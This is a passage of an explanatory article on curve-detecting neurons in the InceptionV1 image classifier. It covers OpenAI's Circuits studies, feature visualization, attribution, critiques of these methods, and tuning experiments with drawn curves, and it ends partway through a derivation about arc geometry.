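# Curve Detectors and Curve Circuits in InceptionV1

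## The network, its neurons and the dispute over whether they mean anything

Curve detectors are neurons in an image-recognition network that respond to curved lines and boundaries, each most strongly to curves facing a particular way. The best-studied examples are in InceptionV1, a network that a team mostly at Google built in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its training rewarded only correct category labels, so the network developed curve detectors without being explicitly trained to find curves. In 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI published detailed studies of about ten of these neurons, the weights that build them, and a hand-written replacement for them. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by studying their internal parts one at a time. It bears on the larger question of whether single neurons carry out algorithms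 that people can read and check.

### How a convolutional layer computes

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. It takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and each layer turns one stack of number grids into another. Each grid is a channel, and each number in it is an activation, which measures how strongly the channel responds at one position in the image. In this literature "neuron" (or "unit") means a whole channel, because the layer computes every number in a channel with the same weights, in effect sliding one small detector across the image.

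To find the value of neuron k at position (x, y), the layer looks at a small window of the previous layer around that position, multiplies each number there by a weight, and adds everything up:

z_k(x, y) = b_k + Σ w_k,c(i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j)

The sum runs over every neuron c of the previous layer and every offset (i, j) in the window (25 offsets for a 5×5 window). The constant b_k is the bias, and the result z_k is the pre-activation. The layer then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero, to produce the activation.

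When the earlier neuron fires at a given offset, a positive weight there excites the later neuron and a negative weight inhibits it. Since the weights depend on position, the 25 weights linking one neuron to another form a small picture. Suppose an earlier neuron detects short vertical edges, and its weights to a later neuron are positive down the middle column and negative elsewhere. The later neuron will then respond to a long vertical edge. Much of the work on curves consists of reading pictures like this one.

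### InceptionV1 up to layer 4a

The curve studies concern the early part of the network. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) gives the size of every layer, from which we can calculate a neuron's receptive field, the patch of the original image that can affect the neuron's value at a single position.

| Layer | Operation | Grid | Neurons | Widest receptive field (pixels) |
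|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution | 112×112 | 64 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | max pooling, then 1×1 convolution | 56×56 | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 56×56 | 192 | 19 |
| 3a | max pooling, then Inception block | 28×28 | 256 | 59 |
| 3b | Inception block | 28×28 | 480 | 91 |
| 4a | max pooling, then Inception block | 14×14 | 512 | 171 |

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 window and halves the resolution of the grid. The names 3a, 3b and 4a are short for mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a. A number after the colon identifies a neuron by its channel, so 3b:379, the curve detector that the OpenAI group studied most, is channel 379 of layer 3b. The curve detectors in 3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, so only an arc of a circle that size fits in a neuron's receptive field.

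The layers from 3a onwards are nine Inception blocks. Each block sends its input through four parallel branches. One applies a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at a single position. Two others end in a 3×3 and a 5×5 convolution, and the last applies max pooling followed by a 1×1 convolution. In 3b these branches produce 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, which the block stacks as input for the next layer. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the network to process visual information at several scales at once.

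Neurons with similar functions tend to be in the same branch. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) counted 30 curve-related neurons in 3b, including detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes as well as plain curves. All 30 are in the 5×5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The odds of this by chance are below one in 10^20. Voss and colleagues acknowledge that the branch's larger window may partly explain the grouping, but the 5×5 branch of 3a has the same window size and specializes in colour.

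Large convolutions require a lot of computation, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches each begin with a 1×1 convolution that cuts the number of channels. In the 5×5 branch of 3b, this bottleneck reduces the 256 channels of 3a to 32. A direct 5×5 convolution from 256 channels to 96 would need 614,400 weights, while the two-step version needs 84,992.

The weights are hard to read because every connection between a neuron in 3a and a curve detector in 3b passes through 32 intermediate channels, so no single weight joins the two. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the two sets of weights together and treats the product as one connection. The paper acknowledges that this ignores the ReLU between them. When an intermediate channel's sum is negative, the real network passes on zero, but the multiplied weights pass on a negative number. The pictures of curve weights therefore summarize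 the computation closely but can differ from it in places.

### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

*Zoom In* set out the group's programme, and most of its vocabulary is still in use. A feature is a quantity that the network computes from the image. The essay identifies features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron. A feature counts as meaningful if it responds to a property that a person could put into words, such as the presence of a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For instance, one neuron in layer 4c responds to cars by combining window detectors at the top of its receptive field with wheel detectors at the bottom. The circuit consists of those detectors, the car neuron and the weights between them.

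Many neurons do not fit this scheme. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. They call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 different relations, so one can learn very little from reading it.

They explain such neurons by superposition. In the layer after 4c, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron. This uses fewer neurons and does little harm so long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture. It is geometrically possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular.

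*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that polysemanticity is an observed phenomenon and superposition is one theory of its cause. Neurons could be polysemantic even in a layer with no more features than neurons, if the features lay along perpendicular directions that did not line up with the neurons. Either way, the neuron would be the wrong unit to study, which is why later researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, models used to look for the directions instead.

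### The dispute of 2020

By 2020 researchers had reported many neurons that seemed to detect recognizable things. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk from that year, Chris Olah of OpenAI traced such reports back to 2013 and acknowledged that other research was sceptical of them. He gave the example of a neuron in layer 4b that fires for pictures of dogs' heads. It might detect heads, snouts, or a texture of fur found only on heads. He said machine learning had no tradition of evaluating such claims, so the disagreement was unsurprising.

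Much of the scepticism came from work on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed the images to people and to four networks, including GoogLeNet, the version of InceptionV1 that Szegedy's team entered in the 2014 ImageNet competition. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and GoogLeNet 31.2%. This result counts against the view that the network recognizes objects by assembling curves into outlines.

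Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the "texture" in the test's images included colour and pieces of contour, and that it filled the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50, another convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline, but only 28% with a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up local shape. The pieces in the finer grid are about 37 pixels wide, too small to hold much of an arc with a radius of 60 pixels. Burgert and colleagues did not test InceptionV1, so the result applies to it only by analogy, but heavy reliance on local shape is roughly what one would expect of a network that uses curve detectors.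 Both experiments measure the network's final answers, and a network could contain good curve detectors and still decide mostly by texture.

A more radical doubt concerned patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. They argued that these alterations exploit "non-robust features", patterns that predict the category but are brittle and make no sense to people. As evidence, they labelled each altered image with the wrong category that the alteration aimed at, then trained a new network on these images. The new network could still classify ordinary photographs, so the invisible patterns must have carried real information. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) narrows this conclusion to exclude some adversarial images,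 which use no such features and work only because of blind spots in one particular set of weights. Still, if useful invisible patterns exist, a neuron that looks like a curve detector might respond partly to them, and looking at the images that activate it most strongly would not reveal this.

Other critics accepted that interpretable neurons exist but doubted that they matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared how selective each unit was for a single category with how important it was to the network's output. Selectivity predicted importance poorly, and in early layers the more selective units tended to matter less. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that removing one unit often seriously harms performance on a few categories without affecting the rest, and that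 overall accuracy obscures this harm. Neither result transfers easily to curve detectors. A curve detector fires for clocks, cups and wheels, so a measure of category selectivity would rate it low however precisely it responded to curves.

Research on language models also gave reason for caution about interpreting single neurons. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" that seemed to capture whether a product review was favourable. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed it and found that a classifier built on the remaining neurons could detect sentiment almost as well as before. A hundred neurons picked at random did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron did track sentiment, but so did the rest of the model, so it was wrong to interpret the neuron as the place where the model stored information about sentiment.

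Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, turned these worries into a criticism of method, citing *Zoom In* among their examples. They argued that a striking picture of what excites a neuron encourages people to assume, usually without testing, that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a definite part of the task, and that it is typical of the network. In an example they borrowed, a neuron responds to random noise, but a search for its ideal input may return a plain grey square instead of noise.

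The two sides agreed more about the standard of proof than their conclusions suggest. Olah and colleagues had also asked for falsifiable claims. They had argued that small circuits supply them, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They called their own main claims speculative. The field lacked a case worked through in enough detail for a sceptic to say exactly where it failed.

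### Why curves, and what the group claimed about them

Curves suited this purpose for practical reasons. Nearly everyone accepts that the first layer of a vision network contains Gabor filters, which detect edges at a given angle, and a curve detector is only a modest step beyond an edge detector. Claims of detectors for ears or faces met with strong doubt. Curves are also easy to draw, so an experimenter can vary their radius or angle, which is much harder to do with a dog's head. Layer 3b is also close enough to the input that researchers can trace the weights back to the pixels.

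The studies appeared in the Circuits thread, a series of short articles and invited commentary in the online journal Distill. *Zoom In* opened the thread on 10 March 2020 with a brief discussion of curves and a promise of more. The group began writing a single paper on the curve family, then split it into three, on how the neurons behave, how they are built and how they compare between models. *Curve Detectors*, on behaviour, came out later in 2020. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), published on 30 January 2021, covered construction and the hand-written copy. The third article never appeared in the thread, which has nine articles. Distill (2021) announced on 2 July that it would pause for at least a year because its volunteer editors had burned out. Existing threads could still add articles, so the pause did not in itself rule out a third curve paper, but the journal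 never resumed.

*Curve Detectors* separates four claims from the easier observation that strong firing usually means a curve is present.

The first, causality, is that the neurons respond to curves themselves and not to something that tends to accompany them. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 are of clocks, so these photographs alone cannot show whether it responds to curves or to clocks. Testing this requires showing which part of an image produces the response, or building an image from scratch to see what makes the neuron fire.

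Generality means that the neurons respond to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. Photographs vary in all of these properties at once, so testing for generality requires artificial images that change one property and keep the others constant.

Purity is the claim that the neurons have no meaningful second function. It is the hardest of the four claims to establish because it requires showing that something does not exist. Weak responses must be examined as well as strong ones, since a polysemantic neuron might show its second meaning only in weak responses. No finite set of images can rule out every alternative, so the article argues only that any second function would have to be rare.

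The last claim is that the family of neurons covers curves in every orientation. Testing it requires measuring all of the neurons around the full 360 degrees, and one clear gap would refute it.

All four claims are about what makes the neurons fire. They don't address Morcos and his colleagues' question of how much the network depends on these neurons to classify an object. A neuron could meet all four conditions and the network could still do without it.

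## What makes a curve neuron fire in photographs

The OpenAI group first built images that excite each curve detector as strongly as possible, then looked at how the neurons respond to photographs from ImageNet, InceptionV1's training set. Some of the photograph experiments took a lot of manual work, so the group ran them on a single neuron, 3b:379.

### Images made to excite the neuron

Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise. A computer calculates how a slight change in each pixel's colour would affect the neuron's activation. It shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the calculation on the new image. After enough rounds, the noise turns into a picture that makes the neuron fire very strongly.

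Without constraints, the image fills with noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the neuron but look like nothing in a photograph. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) relate these patterns to adversarial examples and trace them partly to pooling, which leaves a checkerboard in the calculated pixel changes. Their standard recipe runs for 2,560 steps. Each step randomly shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5% and rotates it by up to 5 degrees, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The recipe also represents the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves instead of separate pixels, which limits fine detail. The final picture therefore depends partly on the researchers' choices. Light constraints produce images unlike the network's normal inputs, while heavy ones, such as requiring realistic images, can bring back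 misleading correlations.

Feature visualization is useful because its images contain only things that help the neuron fire, or at least don't hinder it. A photograph of a clock has numerals and hands whether or not the neuron responds to them. Olah and colleagues concluded that feature visualization "establishes a causal link" between curves and the firing of these neurons.

The procedure produced a curve for every curve detector in 3b, and the curve's orientation differed from neuron to neuron. The two sides of the curve tended to have bright, opposite colours, which suggests that the neurons prefer a change of colour at the boundary. Small lines also stuck out at right angles to the curve, an effect the group called combing.

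A single picture might show only one of several things that excite a neuron. To check for this, the group made several pictures of each neuron at once and added a diversity term, which rewards the pictures for differing from one another. The version in *Feature Visualization* first summarizes each picture by how strongly every pair of channels in a layer fires at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y)

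The sum runs over all positions, so the table G captures the picture's style but not its layout. To get the diversity term, the computer adds up the cosine similarity between the tables of every pair of pictures and negates the total. It then maximizes this term and the neuron's activation together.

The test can change the interpretation of a neuron. The ordinary visualization of 4a:143 had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to detect the texture of fur instead. Photographs were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with fur-like colour and texture. For 4e:55, the polysemantic neuron described earlier, the diverse pictures included cats, foxes and cars.

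Even under this pressure, optimizing for the curve detectors produced only curves. The group took this as strong evidence that the neurons are not polysemantic in the usual sense of responding about equally to different kinds of stimulus. It is weaker evidence against a faint response to something other than curves, because the optimization favors strong responses and could easily miss a stimulus that produces only a third of the maximum.

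### How often the neuron fires, and for what

The group recorded the pre-activation of 3b:379 across ImageNet photographs to measure weak responses as well as strong ones. The activation is zero whenever the neuron doesn't fire, so it doesn't show how close the neuron came. The mean pre-activation is about −200. The neuron fires at about 11% of positions, or roughly 86 positions on the layer's 28×28 grid in an average photograph.

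Above zero, the frequency of activations falls exponentially as they get stronger, so each fixed increase in activation divides the frequency by the same factor. If the frequency halved with every 100 units, for example, activations near 800 would be 256 times rarer than those just above zero. Strong responses are therefore a tiny fraction of all responses.

The group then sampled photographs at random from each part of the range. The strongest responses came from curves much like the one in the feature visualization. Weak positive responses came from curves that were too flat, at the wrong angle or otherwise imperfect. Images with responses near zero mostly had straight lines or no arcs, though some had curves about 45 degrees off the preferred orientation. The most negative responses came from curves more than 45 degrees off. Curves facing the wrong way therefore inhibit the neuron more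 strongly than images without any curve do.

To put numbers on this pattern, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. The group had divided the activation range into bins 100 units wide and drawn the same number of images from each. Cammarata used four labels:

- **Curve:** a curve at a similar orientation to the one in the feature visualization, crossing most of the image's width.
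- **Imperfect curve:** a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as being too flat, having an angle that interrupts the arc, or facing slightly the wrong way.
- **Unrelated:** no curve.
- **Opposing curve:** a curve more than 45 degrees away from the orientation in the feature visualization.

The labels separated cleanly by activation, and when the neuron fired strongly the image was almost always a curve. Hiding the activations kept Cammarata from fitting the labels to the neuron. But Cammarata knew the hypothesis, and one person's labels don't show how far other people would agree, particularly about what counts as an imperfect curve. After labelling hundreds of curves, Cammarata also began to see afterimages and could not always tell whether a faint curve was really there.

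### Counting responses and weighing them

Sampling equally from every bin makes the neuron look better than it would in ordinary use, because rare strong responses get as much space as common weak ones. When the group rescaled the results to match the true frequencies, the strong responses became too rare to see on the chart. Most of the images labelled as curves lay in the range where the neuron fired weakly or not at all, so by this measure it misses most curves.

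A precision-recall curve is the usual way to grade a detector. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects. The researchers chose not to give one because recall would depend mainly on the huge number of cases in which the neuron fired weakly or not at all. Even if only a small share of those cases were mislabelled, the mistakes would outnumber all the clear curves in the dataset. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves the study without a usable estimate of how many curves the neuron misses.

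"Curve Detectors" weights each activation level a by a · p(a), its contribution to the neuron's expected value, or average output, where p(a) is how often that activation occurs. An activation of zero sends no signal to the next layer, so it has no weight, and one activation of 400 counts as much as four of 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

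The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 image patches to show how much the two ways of counting can differ. "Curves" includes imperfect curves.

| Activation | Patches | Curves among them | Total output | Output from curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 95 | 19 | 4,750 | 950 |
| 300 | 12 | 9 | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| 800 | 3 | 3 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| All | 1,000 | 49 | 10,750 | 6,050 |

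A detector that required an activation of 300 would miss the 37 of 49 curves that fall in the top two rows, or about three quarters of them. Only 31 of the 110 patches that make the neuron fire are curves (28%), but they supply 6,050 of the 10,750 units of output (56%). If the 18 curves in the silent row were all labelling mistakes, a mistake rate of only 2%, recall at the 300 threshold would rise from 24% to 39%, while the curves' share of output would not change.

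The remaining 45% of the real neuron's output comes from images in which Cammarata did not find a suitable curve. The group suggested that these images were mislabelled or that noise in them made the neuron misfire. The figures are equally compatible with the neuron also responding weakly to some other feature that many images share. The percentage is also uncertain because weak and moderate activations are common enough to supply much of the total output, but the bins that contain them had no more labelled images than the rest.

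It is also debatable whether a neuron's influence is proportional to its activation. The group noted that there is a case for giving strong responses extra weight, because the max pooling between 3b and 4a often discards a weak response next to a strong one.

Evidence from another network suggests the opposite. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss (its training error) changed on each image. They ranked the images by how strongly each channel responded to them. On average, the top 100 of 50,000 images accounted for only 1.5% of a channel's total effect. In the first two groups of layers after the initial convolution, the top tenth of images accounted for 15% and 17% of the effect, somewhat more than the 10% expected if every image mattered equally.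 In the last group, the top tenth accounted for 39%.

The comparison with 3b:379 is loose because Oikarinen and Weng averaged each channel over the whole image, so an image with one perfect curve in a corner could rank low. Still, if early layers of InceptionV1 behave similarly, weak responses account for much of what the neuron does, and the unexplained 45% matters. The same study describes a neuron near the end of ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, a second function that its top images alone would not reveal. The labelling study of 3b:379 did cover the weak range, but its labels distinguish only kinds of curve and would group everything else as "unrelated".

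### Which part of the photograph is responsible

An activation is one number for a whole patch of an image and does not show which part of the patch caused it. The labels alone were therefore not enough to tell whether 3b:379 responds to curves or to clocks. To find out, the group used attribution, which splits a neuron's response into contributions from the neurons in the previous layer.

A pre-activation is a weighted sum, so each input's contribution is simple to calculate. Each neuron c of layer 3a, at each offset (i, j) in the window, contributes its activation multiplied by its weight, a_c(x + i, y + j) · w_c(i, j). The 256 neurons and 25 offsets give 6,400 contributions. Their sum plus the bias only approximates the pre-activation of 3b:379 because of the bottleneck.

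A list of 6,400 numbers is hard to interpret, so the group turned it back into a picture. They took the absolute value of every contribution so that features that inhibited the neuron would appear alongside those that excited it. They then ran feature visualization on layer 3a, with these values as the target instead of a single neuron. The result is a grey, partly transparent drawing of the features that affected the neuron's response to that photograph.

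In the clock photographs, the drawings showed the curve, which suggests that the neuron responded to the curve and not to clocks. More surprisingly, the drawings also showed subtle curves in many of the images that excited the neuron but in which Cammarata had found no suitable curve. The group concluded that 3b:379 seemed to be better than a human at detecting curves in these cases, and that part of the unexplained 45% was human error.

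This last step risks being circular. The weights are the same for every photograph, and the large ones follow the shape of a curve. Even if scattered texture excited the neuron by accident, the largest contributions would tend to lie along that shape, and a drawing of them could look like a faint curve. The drawings are still informative because the activations come from the photograph, but they cannot fully separate a curve in the image from a curve in the weights. A stronger test would be to paint over only the supposed curve in the photograph and see whether the neuron's response falls.

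The group also tried using attribution as a practical way to trace curves. Applied to the whole family of curve neurons, it traced the lines and curves in a photograph but added unwanted perpendicular strokes. A second prototype adjusted the equations of smooth curves until they excited the right neurons, and could fit outlines to butterflies. The group did not compare either method in detail with existing curve-tracing algorithms, and thought algorithms tuned for the purpose would probably do better.

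### Whether feature visualization can establish a cause

The claim about causality relied heavily on feature visualization, and later research has given reasons to doubt that method. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) challenged it with altered networks, a test on an ordinary network and a mathematical argument. The altered networks, though the most striking part of the paper, are the least relevant to curve detectors.

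They began with a unit F in the last layer of InceptionV1 that responds to feathers, and a unit D that responds to donuts. They wanted a new unit, A, that would behave like F on photographs but whose visualization would show a donut. To build it they trained a small separate network, E, that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualization. They then wired up two intermediate units, with k a large constant:

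B = max(0, D − k · E)

C = max(0, F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

The detector E outputs 1 when the input is a photograph, which makes B zero and A equal to F. During feature visualization E outputs 0, which makes C zero and A equal to D. E was right 99.5% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer a circuit like this, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, they could make a unit's visualization resemble the Mona Lisa.

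A second technique, which needed no detector, relied on the fact that feature visualization usually drives units far beyond any activation that photographs produce. The researchers added units to ResNet-50 that are inactive in the normal range and dominate above it. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

These results matter to an auditor who has to inspect a network someone else built and may have tampered with. Nobody had tampered with InceptionV1 to mislead the OpenAI group, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such tampering may rarely be plausible. But the second technique points to a problem that can arise without tampering. Feature visualization examines a neuron at activations that photographs seldom or never produce, and the neuron could behave differently there.

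To see whether ordinary networks have this problem, Geirhos and colleagues tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They made visualizations for units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one category, such as a kind of cat. If a visualization explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity in every layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

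The failure could be due only to visualizations being unusual images, so the researchers recalculated the scale with photographs from two other collections, one with no ImageNet categories. Photographs of the same category in these collections still resembled each other much more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

This is good evidence about category units but weak evidence about 3b:379. A visualization of a cat unit can reach the last layer by many routes through the network, while only a few layers separate a curve detector from the pixels. Geirhos and colleagues also say that a visualization may reasonably differ from photographs in its low-level features, and curves are low-level features. The equivalent test for 3b:379 would compare the neurons in conv2d2 and 3a that its visualization activates with those that photographs of curves activate.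 Attribution provides part of this comparison, since it identifies the 3a neurons responsible for the response to a photograph.

The mathematical argument applies to neurons in any layer. Feature visualization finds where a function is largest (or smallest), but you can infer very little about the rest of the function from these extremes. For example, two functions of one variable can have the same minimum and maximum at the same two points. One stays at the minimum until halfway between those points and then climbs, while the other climbs at once and reaches the maximum by halfway. The extremes can't distinguish the two functions, even though their values at the halfway point are as different as they can be. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a function's values from its extremes can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always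 guessing the value halfway between the minimum and maximum. The proof concerns the worst case, and the researchers leave open how often training produces neurons that would mislead in this way.

Experiments with people suggest that feature visualizations are informative, but no more so than photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly excite a channel of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would also excite it. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Hand-picking channels that looked easy to interpret made no significant difference.

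Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the causal claim more directly. They covered part of a photograph with a grey or coloured square in one of two places and asked participants which version would excite the unit more. Someone who knows what causes the unit to fire should be able to answer. Participants scored about 67% with feature visualizations, 66% to 67% with photographs and other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples. The units came only from the 3×3 and pooling branches of InceptionV1, so the test left out the curve detectors of 3b, which are all in the 5×5 branch. Both experiments also measure what people learn from a picture, and a curve is easier to recognize than most of what feature visualization produces.

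Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) say in *VITAL* that current methods often produce unrecognizable images with repeated patterns. They try to improve the pictures by steering the optimization towards the statistics of real images. The resulting pictures may be easier to understand, but they still show the maximum, so the mathematical objection still applies.

A more effective reply is to look at photographs across the whole range of activations. The OpenAI group had said from the start that nothing could replace this. Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to show what causes a neuron to fire, and photographs to show how it behaves in practice and whether it has a second function. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using feature visualization to explore rather than confirm, and always alongside photographs. They add that photographs are not foolproof, since two functions can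 share their ten highest points and still differ near them. This objection is strong against a gallery of top images but weaker against the labelling study, which also sampled weak, zero and negative responses.

The two kinds of evidence for 3b:379 agree fairly well. Feature visualization shows that a curve alone, without a clock or wheel, is enough to make the neuron fire, and no later criticism undermines that. The photographs show that curves also account for its strong responses in ordinary use. But clear curves are rare in ImageNet, and they aren't labeled with their angle or radius. Photographs were therefore a poor way to measure how the response depends on either, so the group had to draw its own curves.

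## Responses to drawn curves, angles and rotated images

Neuroscientists have long used simple drawings to isolate the effect of a single property on a cell. They show an animal drawings that vary the property in small steps and plot the strength of the cell's response at each step, which gives a tuning curve. The OpenAI group modelled its drawings on experiments that had looked for curve-detecting cells in the brain.

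A network trained only on photographs might not respond normally to drawings. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested this in AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, with 362 images of simple shapes that neuroscientists had used in experiments on monkeys. In the convolutional layers, the shapes produced, on average, at least as wide a range of responses as photographs. In the last few layers, the range was a half to a third as wide as for photographs, perhaps because those layers respond to combinations of properties that simple shapes lack. Layer 3b of InceptionV1 is an early convolutional layer, so drawings should produce a normal range of responses there.

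Drawings test only the properties somebody thinks to vary. If 3b:379 also responded to fur, drawn arcs would not reveal it. Drawings are therefore good evidence about generality and about how the family covers the different orientations, but weaker evidence that a neuron responds only to curves.

### Rotating the photographs

In one experiment, researchers took photographs that make one curve detector fire, rotated them, and recorded how the whole family of curve detectors in 3b responded at each angle. They called the result a joint tuning curve. As the photographs turned, the first neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron with the next preferred orientation started. Each neuron's response formed a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and together the bumps spanned the full 360 degrees, with some gaps between them.

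Curve detectors need to cover all 360 degrees of orientation because a curve, unlike a straight line, looks different after half a turn. Line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this behaviour with a definition from group theory. A function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in some set,

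f(g · x) = g · f(x)

x is the image around one position, and f(x) lists the activations of the ten curve detectors in order of preferred orientation. On the left, g rotates the image, and on the right, it moves each number along the list. If the ten neurons were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and rotating the image by 36 degrees would move every number one place. With invented numbers, a response of (0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) would become (0, 0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The real neurons satisfy the definition only approximately, and some other families are missing rotated copies.

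Rotation is a useful test because the researchers chose the photographs by looking at one neuron, so the others could easily have failed to respond. If one neuron detected curves and its supposed neighbour detected a texture that often comes with curves, rotated images chosen for the first would not reliably excite the second. Instead, as the images rotated, the response passed from one neuron to the next, which is good evidence that all of them detect the same thing at different angles.

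The rotation experiment is weaker evidence about what the neurons respond to. When a photograph of a clock rotates, its numerals and hands rotate too, so the experiment cannot show whether a neuron responds to the curve or to something that accompanies it. The experiment also used images that already make a neuron fire, so a family of neurons could pass the test even if its members responded differently to other images.

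Units in convolutional networks can have several response peaks instead of a single bump. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared such units with cells in a visual area of the monkey brain. As an object turned, the cells often had a single, roughly bell-shaped peak in their responses, while the network units typically had several. The comparison with curve detectors is loose, since some of those units came from AlexNet's second-to-last layer and the stimuli were whole objects.

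### Curves drawn from scratch

The photographs had suggested that curve detectors are most sensitive to orientation and curvature, so the group wrote a program that draws curves with specified values of each. Curvature is 1 divided by the radius, so a tight curve has high curvature and a straight line has zero. The group drew curves across a grid of these values and recorded each neuron's response to every drawing.

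In a heatmap of the responses, each point stands for one drawing, and its colour shows how strongly the neuron responded. Orientation changes from left to right, and the curves get flatter towards the top, where they are nearly straight lines. A vertical strip therefore shows how the neuron responds to curves of different radii with the same orientation, and a horizontal strip is an ordinary tuning curve for orientation at one radius.

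Varying radius as well as orientation also provides a check on the result. An apparent preference for one orientation at a single radius might be an accident of that particular drawing, but this is less likely if the preference recurs at many radii. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) used the same approach on 15 neurons in 3a that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and found that each had a preferred range of orientations. In a similar test of the two groups of earlier neurons that supply the fine and coarse detail, the responses mostly did not depend on orientation. The tuning of the curve detectors is more convincing because drawn stimuli don't produce orientation tuning in every neuron.

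Simple drawings excited curve detectors very strongly, producing responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average on ImageNet. The most effective drawings had an orientation and curvature similar to those of the neuron's feature visualization.

The exponential distribution of activations gives a rough idea of how rare such a response would be in photographs. Suppose a neuron is silent at 89% of positions, as 3b:379 is, and its positive activations follow an exponential distribution even at the highest values. If the standard deviation includes the silent positions, about one position in 570,000 would produce a response this strong. Each photograph has 784 positions, so this would happen about once in every 730 photographs. The responses to the best drawings are therefore extreme but may still be within the natural range. If so, Geirhos and colleagues' objection that feature visualization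 drives units far beyond this range would apply less here.

The group also varied the colour and brightness of the curves without changing their shape, and compared outlines with filled shapes. They found the neurons largely invariant to these properties. Filling a shape is a significant change because it replaces a line that has the same background on both sides with a single boundary between two shades.

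This invariance is not complete, since Olah and colleagues report that the neurons prefer different colours on the two sides of the curve. "Largely invariant" is still accurate if colour contrast strengthens the response to a curve without determining which curves excite the neuron.

### Why the heatmaps are triangular

The region of strong response in each heatmap is roughly a triangle, narrow at the top and wide at the bottom. The neuron responds to nearly straight curves only within a narrow range of orientations, but to tight curves across a much wider range.

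This follows from the geometry of arcs. As you move along an arc, its direction changes, and the total change depends on the radius. For an arc whose ends are a distance c apart on a circle of radius r (and which is no longer than a semicircle), the total turn is

turn = 2 · arcsin(c / 2r)

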